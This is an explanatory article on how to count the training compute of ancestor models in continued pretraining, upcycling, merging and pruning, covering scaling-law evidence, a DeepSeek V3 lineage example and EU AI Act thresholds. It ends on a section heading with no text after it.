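# Counting the Compute of Ancestor Models: Continued Pretraining, Upcycling and Merging

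## What is a model lineage, and why does it change a declared compute figure?

A model lineage is the network of earlier models and training runs that an AI model's weights come from. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Instead of starting from random values, developers often take an existing set of weights and train it further, enlarge it, cut it down or average it with another set, because this usually takes much less compute than starting again.

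Developers, researchers and regulators gauge a model's scale by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The European Union's AI Act attaches duties to models above a set amount, and forecasters use the same number to estimate a model's likely abilities. When a model inherits much of its training from an earlier one, the developer has to decide how much of that earlier compute to declare, and the decision can make the declared figure several times larger or smaller.

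### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, not the number performed per second. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

The usual approximation for a language model's training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) processed during training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) derives the factor of six from the two halves of a training step. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2N operations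 per token. The backward pass computes how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^10 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The formula leaves out some computation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, ignored the attention operation (the part of the model that relates tokens to one another) because it typically used less than 10% of the total. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that leaving out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors, can bias estimates for small models. The error is modest at large scale. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calculated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the formula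 and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed count, a gap of about 6%.

A mixture-of-experts model contains several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token, so N must count only the active parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active, takes about as much compute per token as an ordinary "dense" model with 10 billion.

One can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed achieved. Across 23 pairs of estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Lineages complicate these estimates because neither method accounts for the state of the weights at the start. If N and D are the same, a run that starts from random weights and one that starts from a finished model use the same compute, though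 the resulting models may be very different.

### From compute to capability

A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Kaplan and colleagues measured performance by loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. They found that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, if the developer chooses the model size well and has enough data. So ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

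Predicting test scores from declared compute takes an outsider one more step, described in *Estimation*, a documentation page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a public database of AI models. The outsider collects models with known compute and benchmark scores, fits an S-shaped curve to them, and reads off the score for a newly declared compute figure. Epoch also runs the procedure in reverse to estimate undisclosed compute from scores.

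Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the upper range of scores attainable at each level of pretraining compute. When they fitted the boundary on older models and checked it on newer ones, the share of models falling under it differed from the expected share by less than 2 percentage points on four of six tasks. In mathematics, the boundary kept moving up. The relationship between compute and scores is therefore usable, but it changes over time and is looser for any single model than for the field as a whole.

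A prediction from the curve depends on counting compute the same way for the new model as for the models used to fit the curve. Epoch AI's compute field includes the compute used to pretrain any base model, so if a developer declares only the latest run, the prediction will generally be too low. Epoch AI's training-time field leaves out the base model, so dividing compute by hours for a fine-tuned model may give a meaningless rate.

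### How one model descends from another

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at some point in training. A successor is a model built from one or more earlier checkpoints. Its parents are the checkpoints that directly supply its starting weights, and its ancestors are those parents, their parents, and so on.

The simplest form of descent is continued pretraining. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Continued pretraining is further large-scale training of an existing checkpoint on new or additional data, usually with the same architecture. Fine-tuning works by the same mechanism on a smaller scale, generally to teach a model a task or a style of answering. In 2024, Heim and Koessler reported that fine-tuning typically used around 1% of pretraining compute, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, excluding one small robotics model.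 The share has since risen for some models. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the later training stages of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used about 20% of the compute budget.

Other operations change the size of the model. In upcycling, developers turn a dense model into a mixture-of-experts model by copying some of its layers into several experts, then train it further so that the copies diverge. Developers can also grow a model by adding layers or widening existing ones. To prune a model, they remove weights or whole layers and usually retrain what is left to recover lost performance.

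When a model's size changes between runs, 6ND applies to each run separately, using that run's N. Suppose a developer prunes the 10-billion-parameter model to 5 billion and retrains it on 1 trillion tokens. The retraining takes 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which brings the total for the whole lineage to 6.3 × 10^23. Multiplying the final size by all 11 trillion tokens would give only 3.3 × 10^23, because it would treat the first 10 trillion tokens as if they had trained the smaller model.

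Merging combines the weights of two or more models arithmetically, with little or no further training. In the simplest version, each weight in the merged model is a weighted average of the corresponding weights in the parent models. The parents are typically fine-tunes of the same base model, according to *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025). Erben and colleagues distinguish merging models trained on different data from averaging several checkpoints within one run, which is closer to ordinary training. In either case, the arithmetic takes almost no compute compared with training.

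In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may learn a great deal, but it receives no weights from the teacher, so the teacher is not, strictly speaking, an ancestor. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) presents a test on model weights that separated fine-tuned, merged and pruned descendants from distilled models, even where their behaviour was similar. A teacher's compute can still matter a good deal. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, point to DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million excludes the training of DeepSeek-R1, even though the developer used R1 as a teacher.

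### The lineage as a graph

A lineage is easier to follow when drawn as a graph, with checkpoints as nodes and training runs or merges as edges. Each edge points from parent to successor. Compute is assigned to the edges. A training run uses 6ND, while a merge joins two or more parents and uses a negligible amount. A teacher model is connected by a different kind of link because it passes on outputs rather than weights.

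Real lineages have this shape. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) draws such a graph, with whole models as nodes, from metadata on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In one example, Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B has links to a Google image model and to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B. Branches also rejoin when developers merge models, and developers often alternate between merging and fine-tuning. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) calls this pattern cyclic, but the graph of checkpoints has no loops because each operation produces a new checkpoint.

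A merged model has shared ancestors, which can lead to double counting. For example, one team might train the same 10-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of code and another might train it on 500 billion tokens of mathematics, each using 3 × 10^22 FLOP, before someone merges the results. Adding up the two histories separately gives 1.26 × 10^24 FLOP, but this counts the original run twice. Counting each run once gives 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

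Outsiders often cannot draw a model's lineage graph. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face document no parentage. Outsiders therefore rely on whatever compute figure the developer declares.

### Three candidate figures

Last-run compute counts only the latest training stage. Cumulative compute counts every distinct training run in the lineage once. The from-scratch equivalent is the compute a newly initialised model would need to match the successor's performance.

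Suppose the developer of the 10-billion-parameter model continues its pretraining for another 2 trillion tokens. The second run uses 6 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^12, or 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is the last-run compute. Cumulative compute is 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Both figures are correct, though the cumulative figure is six times the last-run figure.

A sixfold difference is well beyond ordinary measurement error. It is more than four times the average gap between the two estimation methods, and it exceeds the factor of three either way that Epoch allows for figures it labels "confident". As an illustration, the 2020 scaling law predicts that six times the compute lowers loss by about 9%, nearly as much as ten times the compute would.

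Finding the from-scratch equivalent requires measuring the successor's performance and then using a scaling law or actual training runs to find how much compute a fresh model would need to match it. It can't be calculated from the training records alone. In the example, the answer would be near 7.2 × 10^23 if the first run were worth as much as training from the start on all 12 trillion tokens, and near 1.2 × 10^23 if it had contributed nothing. Experiments are needed to find where it falls in practice. The answer also depends on the performance measure and on the fresh model's size and training recipe, so a from-scratch equivalent is hard to interpret without these details.

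Last-run compute is ambiguous for merged models because a merge is not a training run. The latest stage of the code and mathematics model could mean either branch, both branches, or the averaging step, which used almost no compute.

### Two purposes of a declaration

People use a declared compute figure to predict what a model can do and to decide whether it crosses a legal threshold. The two uses can require different counts.

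For prediction, the best count is the one that tracks performance most closely. An analyst can work with estimates, attach an error range and revise the figure after seeing test results. If half of an ancestor's training was useless to the successor, the analyst should discount that half. The count doesn't depend on who paid for the training or who published the weights.

A legal threshold needs a count that a developer can calculate in advance and an authority can check. The AI Act requires notification within two weeks of a developer knowing that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training begins. A from-scratch equivalent cannot be measured at that stage because there is no finished model. The count must also resist manipulation by developers who would prefer a lower number. It can, however, be crude. The European Commission acknowledges in its *Guidelines on the scope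 of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that training compute is an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities, and Heim and Koessler want thresholds to serve only as an initial filter, with the models that pass it evaluated more closely.

The choice of count can also determine whether a model crosses a regulatory threshold. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as an indicative threshold for general-purpose models, and the AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25. Both figures for the 10-billion-parameter model fall between those thresholds, so the choice matters to a forecaster but doesn't affect the model's classification on compute alone. Suppose instead that a parent with 100 billion parameters was trained on 15 trillion tokens, then continued for 3 trillion more. The last run uses 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the whole lineage uses 1.08 × 10^25. The ratio is again six, but here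 the presumption applies only if the whole lineage is counted.

The difference between the two purposes is clearest when the parent model comes from another developer. Casper and colleagues propose that developers count all the compute they use on a project but exempt existing open resources, partly because provenance records for these are often inconsistent and partly because anyone can use them for free. Under that rule, a company that continues training another developer's open 10-billion-parameter model would declare 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, whereas a company that carried out both runs itself would declare 7.2 × 10^23. The two resulting models could have identical weights. A regulator may have good reasons to treat the companies differently, but a forecaster who relied on the declared figures would predict different capabilities for identical models.

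## How much does a parent's compute help when pretraining continues?

A parent's compute counts in full when the second run continues the first with the same kind of data and the same training settings. If the 10-billion-parameter model trains on its additional 2 trillion tokens this way after its first 10 trillion, the two runs amount to a single 12-trillion-token run, and the model's from-scratch equivalent is its cumulative compute.

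The learning rate complicates continued pretraining. It controls how far each training step moves the weights, and developers usually lower it towards the end of a run so that the model settles. Under the common cosine schedule, the rate falls along a smooth curve that spans the planned length of the run, so anyone who continues afterwards has to train at a very low rate or raise it again. Other schedules hold the rate constant for most of the run and lower it only in a short final "cooldown". To extend such a run, the developer returns to the checkpoint just before the cooldown, continues at the original rate and cools down at the new endpoint. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (2026) applies this method to weather-forecasting models, so that one long run can supply results at several compute budgets.

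Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, found that the two kinds of schedule ended at a similar loss on a language model of about 100 million parameters. A developer therefore loses little by choosing the schedule that is easier to extend. That choice slightly complicates the count, because the parent's cooldown becomes a side branch of the lineage graph. If the last 1 trillion of the parent's 10 trillion tokens were cooldown, the successor inherits only 9 trillion tokens of training, or 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

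For an unbroken run on the same data, a scaling law needs only the total number of tokens:

L = A·(D1 + D2)^(−α) + E

Here L is the loss, D1 and D2 are the tokens in the first and second stages, and E is the loss that would remain after unlimited training. A and α are constants that researchers fit to their experiments.

### What breaks the sum

Developers often continue pretraining to change something about the model, such as its skill at programming. The total number of tokens is then a poor guide. Liew and Kato tested the summed formula on models they had pretrained on web text and then trained on code or mathematics. Its error was more than 13 times that of the best formula they found.

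The most obvious reason a parent's compute only partly carries over is that the successor trains on new data. Only some of what a model learns from web text helps with code, so a token of web text and a token of code aren't interchangeable. Liew and Kato estimate that code and mathematics made up about 0.3% of their web corpus, so the parent had seen very little of the material they later tested the successor on.

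Restarting the learning rate also wastes some compute. When the second stage raises the rate from the low value where the first stage ended, the loss usually rises before it falls, and the model has to train for a while to get back to where it was. Keeping the rate low avoids this but slows learning. In Liew and Kato's test on code, a constant low rate gave a worse final result than a restart.

As the weights adapt to new data, the model may also forget some of what it learned earlier. Developers limit this by replaying old data during the second stage. In one set of Liew and Kato's experiments, a quarter of the second-stage tokens came from the original corpus. Replayed tokens take as much compute as new ones, so part of the last-run compute goes to preserving what the parent learned. Because of forgetting, a successor can also have different from-scratch equivalents on different tests.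 After the successor trains on code, a fresh model might need a very large amount of compute to match it on code but much less to match it on general text.

### Measuring the parent's value in units of data

The idea of converting a parent's training into an equivalent amount of direct training goes back to Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They pretrained models on ordinary text, fine-tuned them on the programming language Python, and compared them with models of the same size trained only on Python. The additional Python that a fresh model needed to reach the same loss was the "effective data transferred", D_T. When Python data was scarce, it followed a simple formula:

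D_T = k·(D_F)^α·N^β

D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters, and N is the number of parameters, excluding embeddings. For transfer from text to Python, the fitted values were k = 1.9 × 10^4, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. Adding other programming languages to the pretraining data raised k to 2.1 × 10^5 and lowered α to 0.096, so the parent helped more when there was little Python data, but its advantage grew more slowly as Python data was added.

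In the paper's main example, a 40-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python did as well as a model trained from scratch on roughly 1,000 times as much Python. The fitted formula gives a multiple of just under 500 for the same case, so the formula is a rough guide. Pretraining on 24 billion characters of ordinary text therefore substituted for about 300 million characters of Python, which makes a character of text worth about a hundredth of a character of Python, measured by performance on Python. The multiple also shrinks quickly as more Python becomes available, because ten times as much fine-tuning data raises D_T, the amount of Python that pretraining replaces, by only about 50%. That cuts the multiple by a factor of more than six.

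The formula alone can't give a from-scratch equivalent in FLOP. Hernandez and colleagues trained each model until it stopped improving, which can take many passes over a small dataset, and 6ND depends on the total tokens processed, including repeats. When they did compare compute, they left out the pretraining because the parent already existed. Fine-tuning looked very efficient in that comparison, as one would expect when counting only last-run compute.

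They also found that pretraining could do harm. When there was plenty of Python to train on, their smallest pretrained models ended up worse than models trained from scratch, and more data didn't close the gap. They called this "ossification" because the pretrained weights seemed to have hardened into a state that adapted poorly. However, they had not tuned the training settings for fine-tuning, and thought better tuning might fix the problem.

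For counting ancestors, the main gap in the formula is that it has no term for how long the parent trained. Barnett's *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a law that includes one:

L = (G + A·p^(−α))·f^(−β) + E

Here p is the parent's number of pretraining tokens plus one, and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. More pretraining shrinks the term A·p^(−α) but does not change G, so pretraining can multiply the value of the fine-tuning data by at most ((G + A)/G)^(1/β), however much compute the parent receives. Beyond some point, more ancestor compute would raise the cumulative figure but barely improve the successor on that task.

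### A law for two stages

Liew and Kato set out to measure how the first stage affects the second. They carried out more than 450 training runs on models with between 15 million and 1 billion parameters. The parents trained on web text. For continued pretraining, the successors then trained on a code corpus or a mathematics corpus, with the learning rate restarted at its original peak. (Other runs enlarged the model between stages.) For each main experiment, Liew and Kato varied the length of both stages and measured the loss on unseen text from the second-stage corpus. The formula that best fitted the results was:

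L = A·D1^(−α1)·D2^(−α2 + α3·log D1) + E

The factor D1^(−α1) reflects that a parent with more training begins the second stage at a lower loss. Increasing D2 lowers the loss further, at a rate given by its exponent. The term α3·log D1 (natural logarithm) weakens that exponent as the parent's training gets longer. So a well-trained parent starts at a lower loss but gains less from each further increase in D2, an effect that Liew and Kato call saturation.

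They compared this law with several alternatives on models of about 100 million parameters. To calculate most of the errors in the table, they repeatedly fitted a formula to all the runs except one and predicted the one left out.

| Formula | Error on code (× 10^−3) | Error on mathematics (× 10^−3) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens summed: A·(D1 + D2)^(−α) + E | 21.3 | 23.5 |
| Additive: A·D1^(−α1) + F·D2^(−α2) + E | 3.913 | 7.443 |
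| Hybrid, the form Barnett used | 2.245 | 3.340 |
| Multiplicative, without the α3 term | 2.095 | 3.147 |
| Multiplicative, with the α3 term | 1.573 | 1.737 |

The winning law has five fitted constants, as do the additive and hybrid formulas, so its lower error doesn't come from having more constants. It also had the lowest error when Liew and Kato replayed old data and when they started from a checkpoint before the cooldown. Starting before the cooldown therefore didn't remove the saturation, which suggests the restarted learning rate isn't the whole cause. The only clear sign of a mechanism they found was that successors of heavily trained parents had larger gradients, which may mean their weights are harder to adjust.

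The fitted coefficients show the size of the effect. On code they were α1 = 0.106, α2 = 0.146 and α3 = 0.004. After a parent has trained on 1 billion tokens, the exponent on D2 is about 0.063, and a tenfold increase in second-stage tokens removes about 13.5% of the loss above E. With a parent trained on 10 billion tokens, the exponent drops to about 0.054 and the same increase removes about 11.7%. These figures are approximate because the paper gives α3 to only one significant figure. (The mathematics coefficients are too sensitive to rounding for the same calculation.)

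The same coefficients let us compare two uses of a fixed amount of compute. For a model trained on 1 billion tokens in each stage, adding 9 billion tokens of web text to the parent's training lowers the reducible loss on code by about 5%, while adding 9 billion tokens of code to the second stage lowers it by about 13.5%. Both resulting models have the same cumulative compute, so an analyst who saw only that figure would predict the same performance from both. The ranking might well be reversed on general text.

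It is harder to calculate how much training from scratch would match continued pretraining. Liew and Kato also fitted a law that includes model size, and a matching law for models trained only on code. In principle, setting the two equal gives the from-scratch equivalent. But for a 1-billion-parameter model with 10 billion tokens in each stage, rounding in α3 alone means the estimate could be anywhere from about 12 billion to 1.6 trillion tokens. The law describes the shape of the curve well, but its published coefficients are too imprecise to convert one developer's declared figure into another's.

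It is uncertain how far the law extends. Taken literally, it predicts that beyond a certain D2, the successors of lightly trained parents overtake those of heavily trained ones, so more ancestor compute would hurt. Liew and Kato looked for this crossover in very long runs on enlarged models. Random variation obscured the differences in the smaller models, and the larger models showed no significant crossover. The exponent on D2 would also turn negative for a large enough D1, but they expect the law to fail well before D1 gets that large. They suggest, as one fix, capping the number of first-stage tokens that count, which is similar in spirit to Barnett's ceiling.

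The largest models in the study had 1 billion parameters, and their parents typically trained on no more than about 74 billion tokens. Frontier parent models train on hundreds of times as many. The study measured loss only on the new domain, so it doesn't show how much the models forgot about the old one or how benchmark scores would change. It is good evidence that summing the token counts from before and after a change of data is wrong, but weaker evidence of how large the correction should be for a large commercial model.

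*Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) still adds the compute of the two stages, but replaces the parent's actual compute with an equivalent pretraining compute, C_pre. This is the compute at which the scaling curve reaches the parent's loss on the target domain. The total is C_pre + C_cpt, where C_cpt is the compute for the second stage. If the 10-billion-parameter parent had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP but was only as good at code as the curve predicts for 10^23, a second stage of 1.2 × 10^23 would bring the total to 2.2 × 10^23.

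The paper uses this total to choose learning rates and batch sizes, but the total is also close to what a forecaster needs. Calculating it requires measuring the parent separately for each target domain, because C_pre differs between domains. It also requires assuming that a checkpoint's loss is enough to summarize its past training. Liew and Kato's results cast some doubt on this assumption, because in their law the rate of further improvement depends on how long the parent trained.

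### When more pretraining makes a worse successor

In Liew and Kato's experiments, a longer-trained parent generally still gave a better successor, though by a shrinking margin. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found cases where it gave a worse one. They fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the training of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% lower on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about the same as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion. Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always helped.

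Training a 1-billion-parameter model on the additional 0.7 trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. The extra training raised the parent's compute by 30% but lowered the fine-tuned model's scores.

Springer and colleagues' proposed explanation is that longer training makes the weights more sensitive to any change. They tested it on models with 15 million to 90 million parameters, trained from scratch on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, the models trained on more tokens lost more of their ability to predict text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. At first, the gains from further pretraining outweigh the harm from this sensitivity, but if the changes to the weights are large enough, the harm eventually becomes larger. The small-model tests also avoided a weakness in the OLMo comparison, where the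 checkpoints came from a single run and so differed in learning rate as well as length of training.

The decline didn't appear in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may avoid it, or may need more tokens before it appears. For now, the decline is a reason not to assume that every additional FLOP in an ancestor adds value, but it doesn't justify a general discount for large parents.

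### The DeepSeek V3 line

DeepSeek used continued pretraining at a much larger scale with its V3 models. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the original is a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. TechNode (2025) reported the release of its successor, V3.1-Base, on 20 August 2025. According to the V3.1 model card, DeepSeek trained the original V3 base checkpoint in two further phases, with 630 billion tokens at a context length (the amount of text the model can handle at once) of 32,000 tokens and 209 billion at 128,000. DeepSeek's release notes round the total to 840 billion tokens and call it continued pretraining.

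In the next step, described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek trained the base checkpoint of V3.1-Terminus, the last version of V3.1, on another 943.7 billion tokens to introduce sparse attention. Sparse attention reduces the compute needed to process long documents by having each token attend to a selection of earlier ones. A warm-up of 2.1 billion tokens trained only the component that selects those earlier tokens, and used negligible compute. If Terminus itself added no pretraining, applying 6ND to each stage gives the following figures.

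| Stage | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 14.8 trillion | 3.29 × 10^24 | 89% |
| V3.1 continued pretraining | 839 billion | 1.86 × 10^23 | 5% |
| V3.2 continued pretraining | 944 billion | 2.10 × 10^23 | 6% |
| Whole lineage | 16.6 trillion | 3.68 × 10^24 | 100% |

The table leaves out post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. It also leaves out V3's context extension of about 126 billion tokens, because the V3.1 card describes its two phases as larger versions of that procedure and doesn't make clear whether V3.1 inherited the earlier one. Including V3's extension would add less than 1%.

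The last-run figure for V3.2's pretraining is about one-eighteenth of the cumulative figure. But the table probably understates the compute used in the later stages, because 6ND ignores attention, which takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. V3's context extension took 119,000 GPU hours for 126 billion tokens, about five times as many hours per token as ordinary pretraining. At that rate, V3.1's additional training would have taken nearly 800,000 GPU hours, or 30% of V3's pretraining time. That is probably too high, since three-quarters of V3.1's tokens were in the shorter-context phase, but the true share could still be well above the 5% in the table.

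V3.1 scored much better than V3-0324, an updated version of V3, on some tests. With extended reasoning off, it scored 56.4 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, up from 43.0, and 31.3 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, up from 13.3. Its score rose only from 90.5 to 91.8 on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, and fell slightly on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. The added scale alone can't plausibly explain the large gains, because 6% more compute lowers loss by only about 0.3% under the 2020 scaling law. DeepSeek also used the additional tokens to extend the context, and it credits post-training for the improvement in tool use and agent tasks.

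V3.2-Exp, an experimental version with the same architecture as V3.2, allows a cleaner comparison because DeepSeek gave it the same post-training strategy as V3.1-Terminus. The main difference was the continued pretraining and the sparse attention that it introduced. The two models performed similarly on standard benchmarks and received closely matched user ratings, although V3.2-Exp did somewhat better on independent long-context tests. Continued pretraining on almost a trillion more tokens therefore reduced the compute needed to process long documents but brought little general improvement. DeepSeek ran this stage at a learning rate of 7.3 × 10^−6, which was the final rate in V3's pretraining and about one-thirtieth of its peak. Such a low rate suits a gentle adaptation, but Liew and Kato's test suggests it works poorly for learning a new domain. The comparison can't rule out that the additional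 tokens improved performance a little while the switch to sparse attention reduced it by about as much.

The final V3.2 was considerably stronger, and DeepSeek reports that it performs comparably to OpenAI's GPT-5. Its post-training used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining, whereas the original V3 used about 0.2% of its GPU hours for post-training. By the 6ND figures, V3.2's post-training probably used more compute than either round of continued pretraining, and it is the more likely source of the improvement.

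## What happens to the count when the successor is a different size?

A developer can add the compute of two training runs even if the model changed size between them, because a FLOP is the same operation in either run. But the total is harder to use for prediction, since scaling curves describe models that keep the same size and architecture throughout training.

Developers enlarge models to add capacity and shrink them to make them cheaper to run. In experiments with enlarged models, the parent's compute has been worth anywhere from nothing to roughly its full amount. A shrunken model depends almost entirely on its parent's training.

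### How upcycling works

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token passes through the same feed-forward weights. A mixture of experts has several alternative sets of these weights, called experts, and a small component called the router picks which experts handle each token.

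Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues introduced upcycling in *Sparse Upcycling* (2022). They took a finished dense checkpoint and replaced half of its feed-forward layers with mixture-of-experts layers, usually with 32 experts each. Every expert began as an exact copy of the layer it replaced. The rest of the model, including the attention layers and embeddings, carried over unchanged. The parent had no router, so the new one started from random weights. They then trained the whole model further, with the parent's batch size and learning rate schedule.

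Whether the new model starts out as good as its parent depends on how it combines the experts' outputs. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025) looks most closely at a version in which the router sends each token to two of eight experts and averages their outputs with weights that sum to one. The experts are identical at first, so the average equals the output of the old dense layer whichever two the router picks. Komatsuzaki and colleagues didn't force the weights to sum to one in their language models, and performance dropped at first.

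Some newer recipes also split the feed-forward layer into narrower experts. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes Nvidia's training software, gives an example in which the software cuts a feed-forward layer into two halves and duplicates each half to make four experts. It also copies the router's starting weights so that the router's top two choices are always one copy of each half, which together reproduce the parent's output.

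As training continues, the router sends different tokens to different experts, and the copies diverge, though perhaps slowly. *Marco-MoE* (2026), a report on upcycled multilingual models, argues that experts do not specialise easily when they start with identical weights. Random noise would make the copies differ from the start, but Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that a little noise had almost no effect on performance and a lot of it hurt. When they gave the experts random weights instead of copies, the model did worse on short runs but caught up on long ones. The training stored in the parent's feed-forward layers therefore helped early on but no longer mattered by the end of a long run.

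### Adding up the stages

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 7 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 7 × 10^9 × 3 × 10^12, or 1.26 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer then upcycles it to eight experts, two of them active for each token. In the design that Liew and colleagues used, feed-forward layers hold three-quarters of the parameters, so running two experts in place of each one multiplies the active parameters by 1.75. Other designs give a slightly higher multiple, so 13 billion active parameters is reasonable for this successor. Training it on another 1 trillion tokens takes 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

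Cumulative compute is 2.04 × 10^23 FLOP, 62% of it from the parent. This total is about twice the European Commission's indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, but the last run alone is below the threshold.

Using all of the successor's roughly 44 billion parameters in 6ND, instead of the 13 billion active ones, would more than triple the estimated compute of the second stage. Applying the final active size to all 4 trillion tokens would give 3.12 × 10^23 FLOP, which is too high by half.

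The correct sum still can't be read off a scaling curve. Liew and colleagues modelled training from scratch with a common formula that separates the effect of data from the effect of size:

L = A·D^(−α) + B·N^(−β) + E

The data term, A·D^(−α), shrinks as the model trains on more tokens, and B·N^(−β) shrinks as the model gets larger. Separate fits to dense models and mixtures of experts gave different constants. Training on ten times as many tokens reduced the data term by about 18% for dense models (α = 0.088) and about 31% for mixtures of experts (α = 0.161). How much a FLOP improves the model therefore depends on the stage in which the developer uses it.

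In the example, 2.04 × 10^23 FLOP would be enough to train the dense model on 4.9 trillion tokens or the mixture of experts on 2.6 trillion. The successor wasn't trained in either of these ways, so neither curve applies to it. Liew and colleagues also tried to cover dense, from-scratch and upcycled training with a single law, but it fitted poorly, so they kept three separate laws.

### What a longer-trained parent adds

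Liew and colleagues tested how the parent's training affects an upcycled successor. They trained dense models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, upcycled them at different points and continued training on the same text. The law that fitted best has the same form as the two-stage law for continued pretraining, which two of the same researchers developed in later work. As in continued pretraining, a longer-trained parent gave the successor a better start but slower later gains. Leaving out the term for this slowdown tripled the prediction error for successors with eight experts, two of them active.

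Under their fitted coefficients, extra compute can lower the data term more when it goes to the successor than to the parent. Suppose each has been trained on 1 billion tokens. Training the parent on 9 billion more lowers the data term by about 6%. The same compute trains the successor on only about 5 billion more, since each token passes through 1.75 times as many parameters, but it lowers the data term by about 12%.

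Liew and colleagues suggest that the layers copied from a heavily trained parent already have weights close to the best ones for a dense model, which leaves the experts little room to diverge. *OLMoE* (2024), a report on an open mixture-of-experts model, gives a similar explanation.

Komatsuzaki and colleagues seem to disagree. They upcycled a vision model at several points in its training and found about the same gain every time. However, they measured the gain against further training of the dense model, whereas a from-scratch equivalent requires a comparison with a newly initialised mixture of experts.

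### Stacking and widening

Developers can also enlarge a dense model without adding experts. Stacking makes it deeper by repeating its whole sequence of layers, so a model with 26 layers becomes one with 52. The stacked model doesn't reproduce its parent's output and has to recover during further training. Width expansion duplicates the neurons in each layer and divides their outgoing weights so that the next layer receives the same totals. The widened model therefore starts out behaving exactly like its parent.

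Liew and Kato tested stacking and width expansion on models of about 100 million parameters, doubling the size each time. Both stages used the same web text, so any failure of the simple sum would come from the change in size and not from new data. For stacking, a formula based on the total number of tokens had about 9 times the error of their two-stage law, and for width expansion it had about 11 times the error.

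The slowdown after a long-trained parent was also stronger for stacking than for continued pretraining on code. Removing the term for this slowdown raised the error by a third for code and almost tripled it for stacking.

### When training from scratch catches up

Liew and Kato then stacked a model of about 0.5 billion parameters to reach 1 billion and compared it with a fresh 1-billion-parameter model. They trained both on the same number of tokens, not counting those used before stacking. The stacked model had the lower loss on short runs, however long the smaller model had trained, but its progress slowed on longer runs and the fresh model eventually overtook it.

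This comparison leaves out the compute used to train the stacked model's parent. At the break-even point, a fresh model trained with the same compute as the stacked model's last run performs equally well, so the from-scratch equivalent equals last-run compute and the parent's contribution is zero. Past that point, the parent's contribution is negative. Suppose a stacked model trains on 100 billion tokens, using 6 × 10^20 FLOP, and a fresh model matches it after 90 billion. The from-scratch equivalent is then 5.4 × 10^20 FLOP, less than the last run alone, so adding the parent's compute moves the declared figure further from the equivalent.

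So even last-run compute can overstate the value of a model's training if the last run is long enough. The developer still benefited from the parent early in that run, because a short last run would have produced a better model than the same amount of training from scratch.

#### Where the 120% figure comes from

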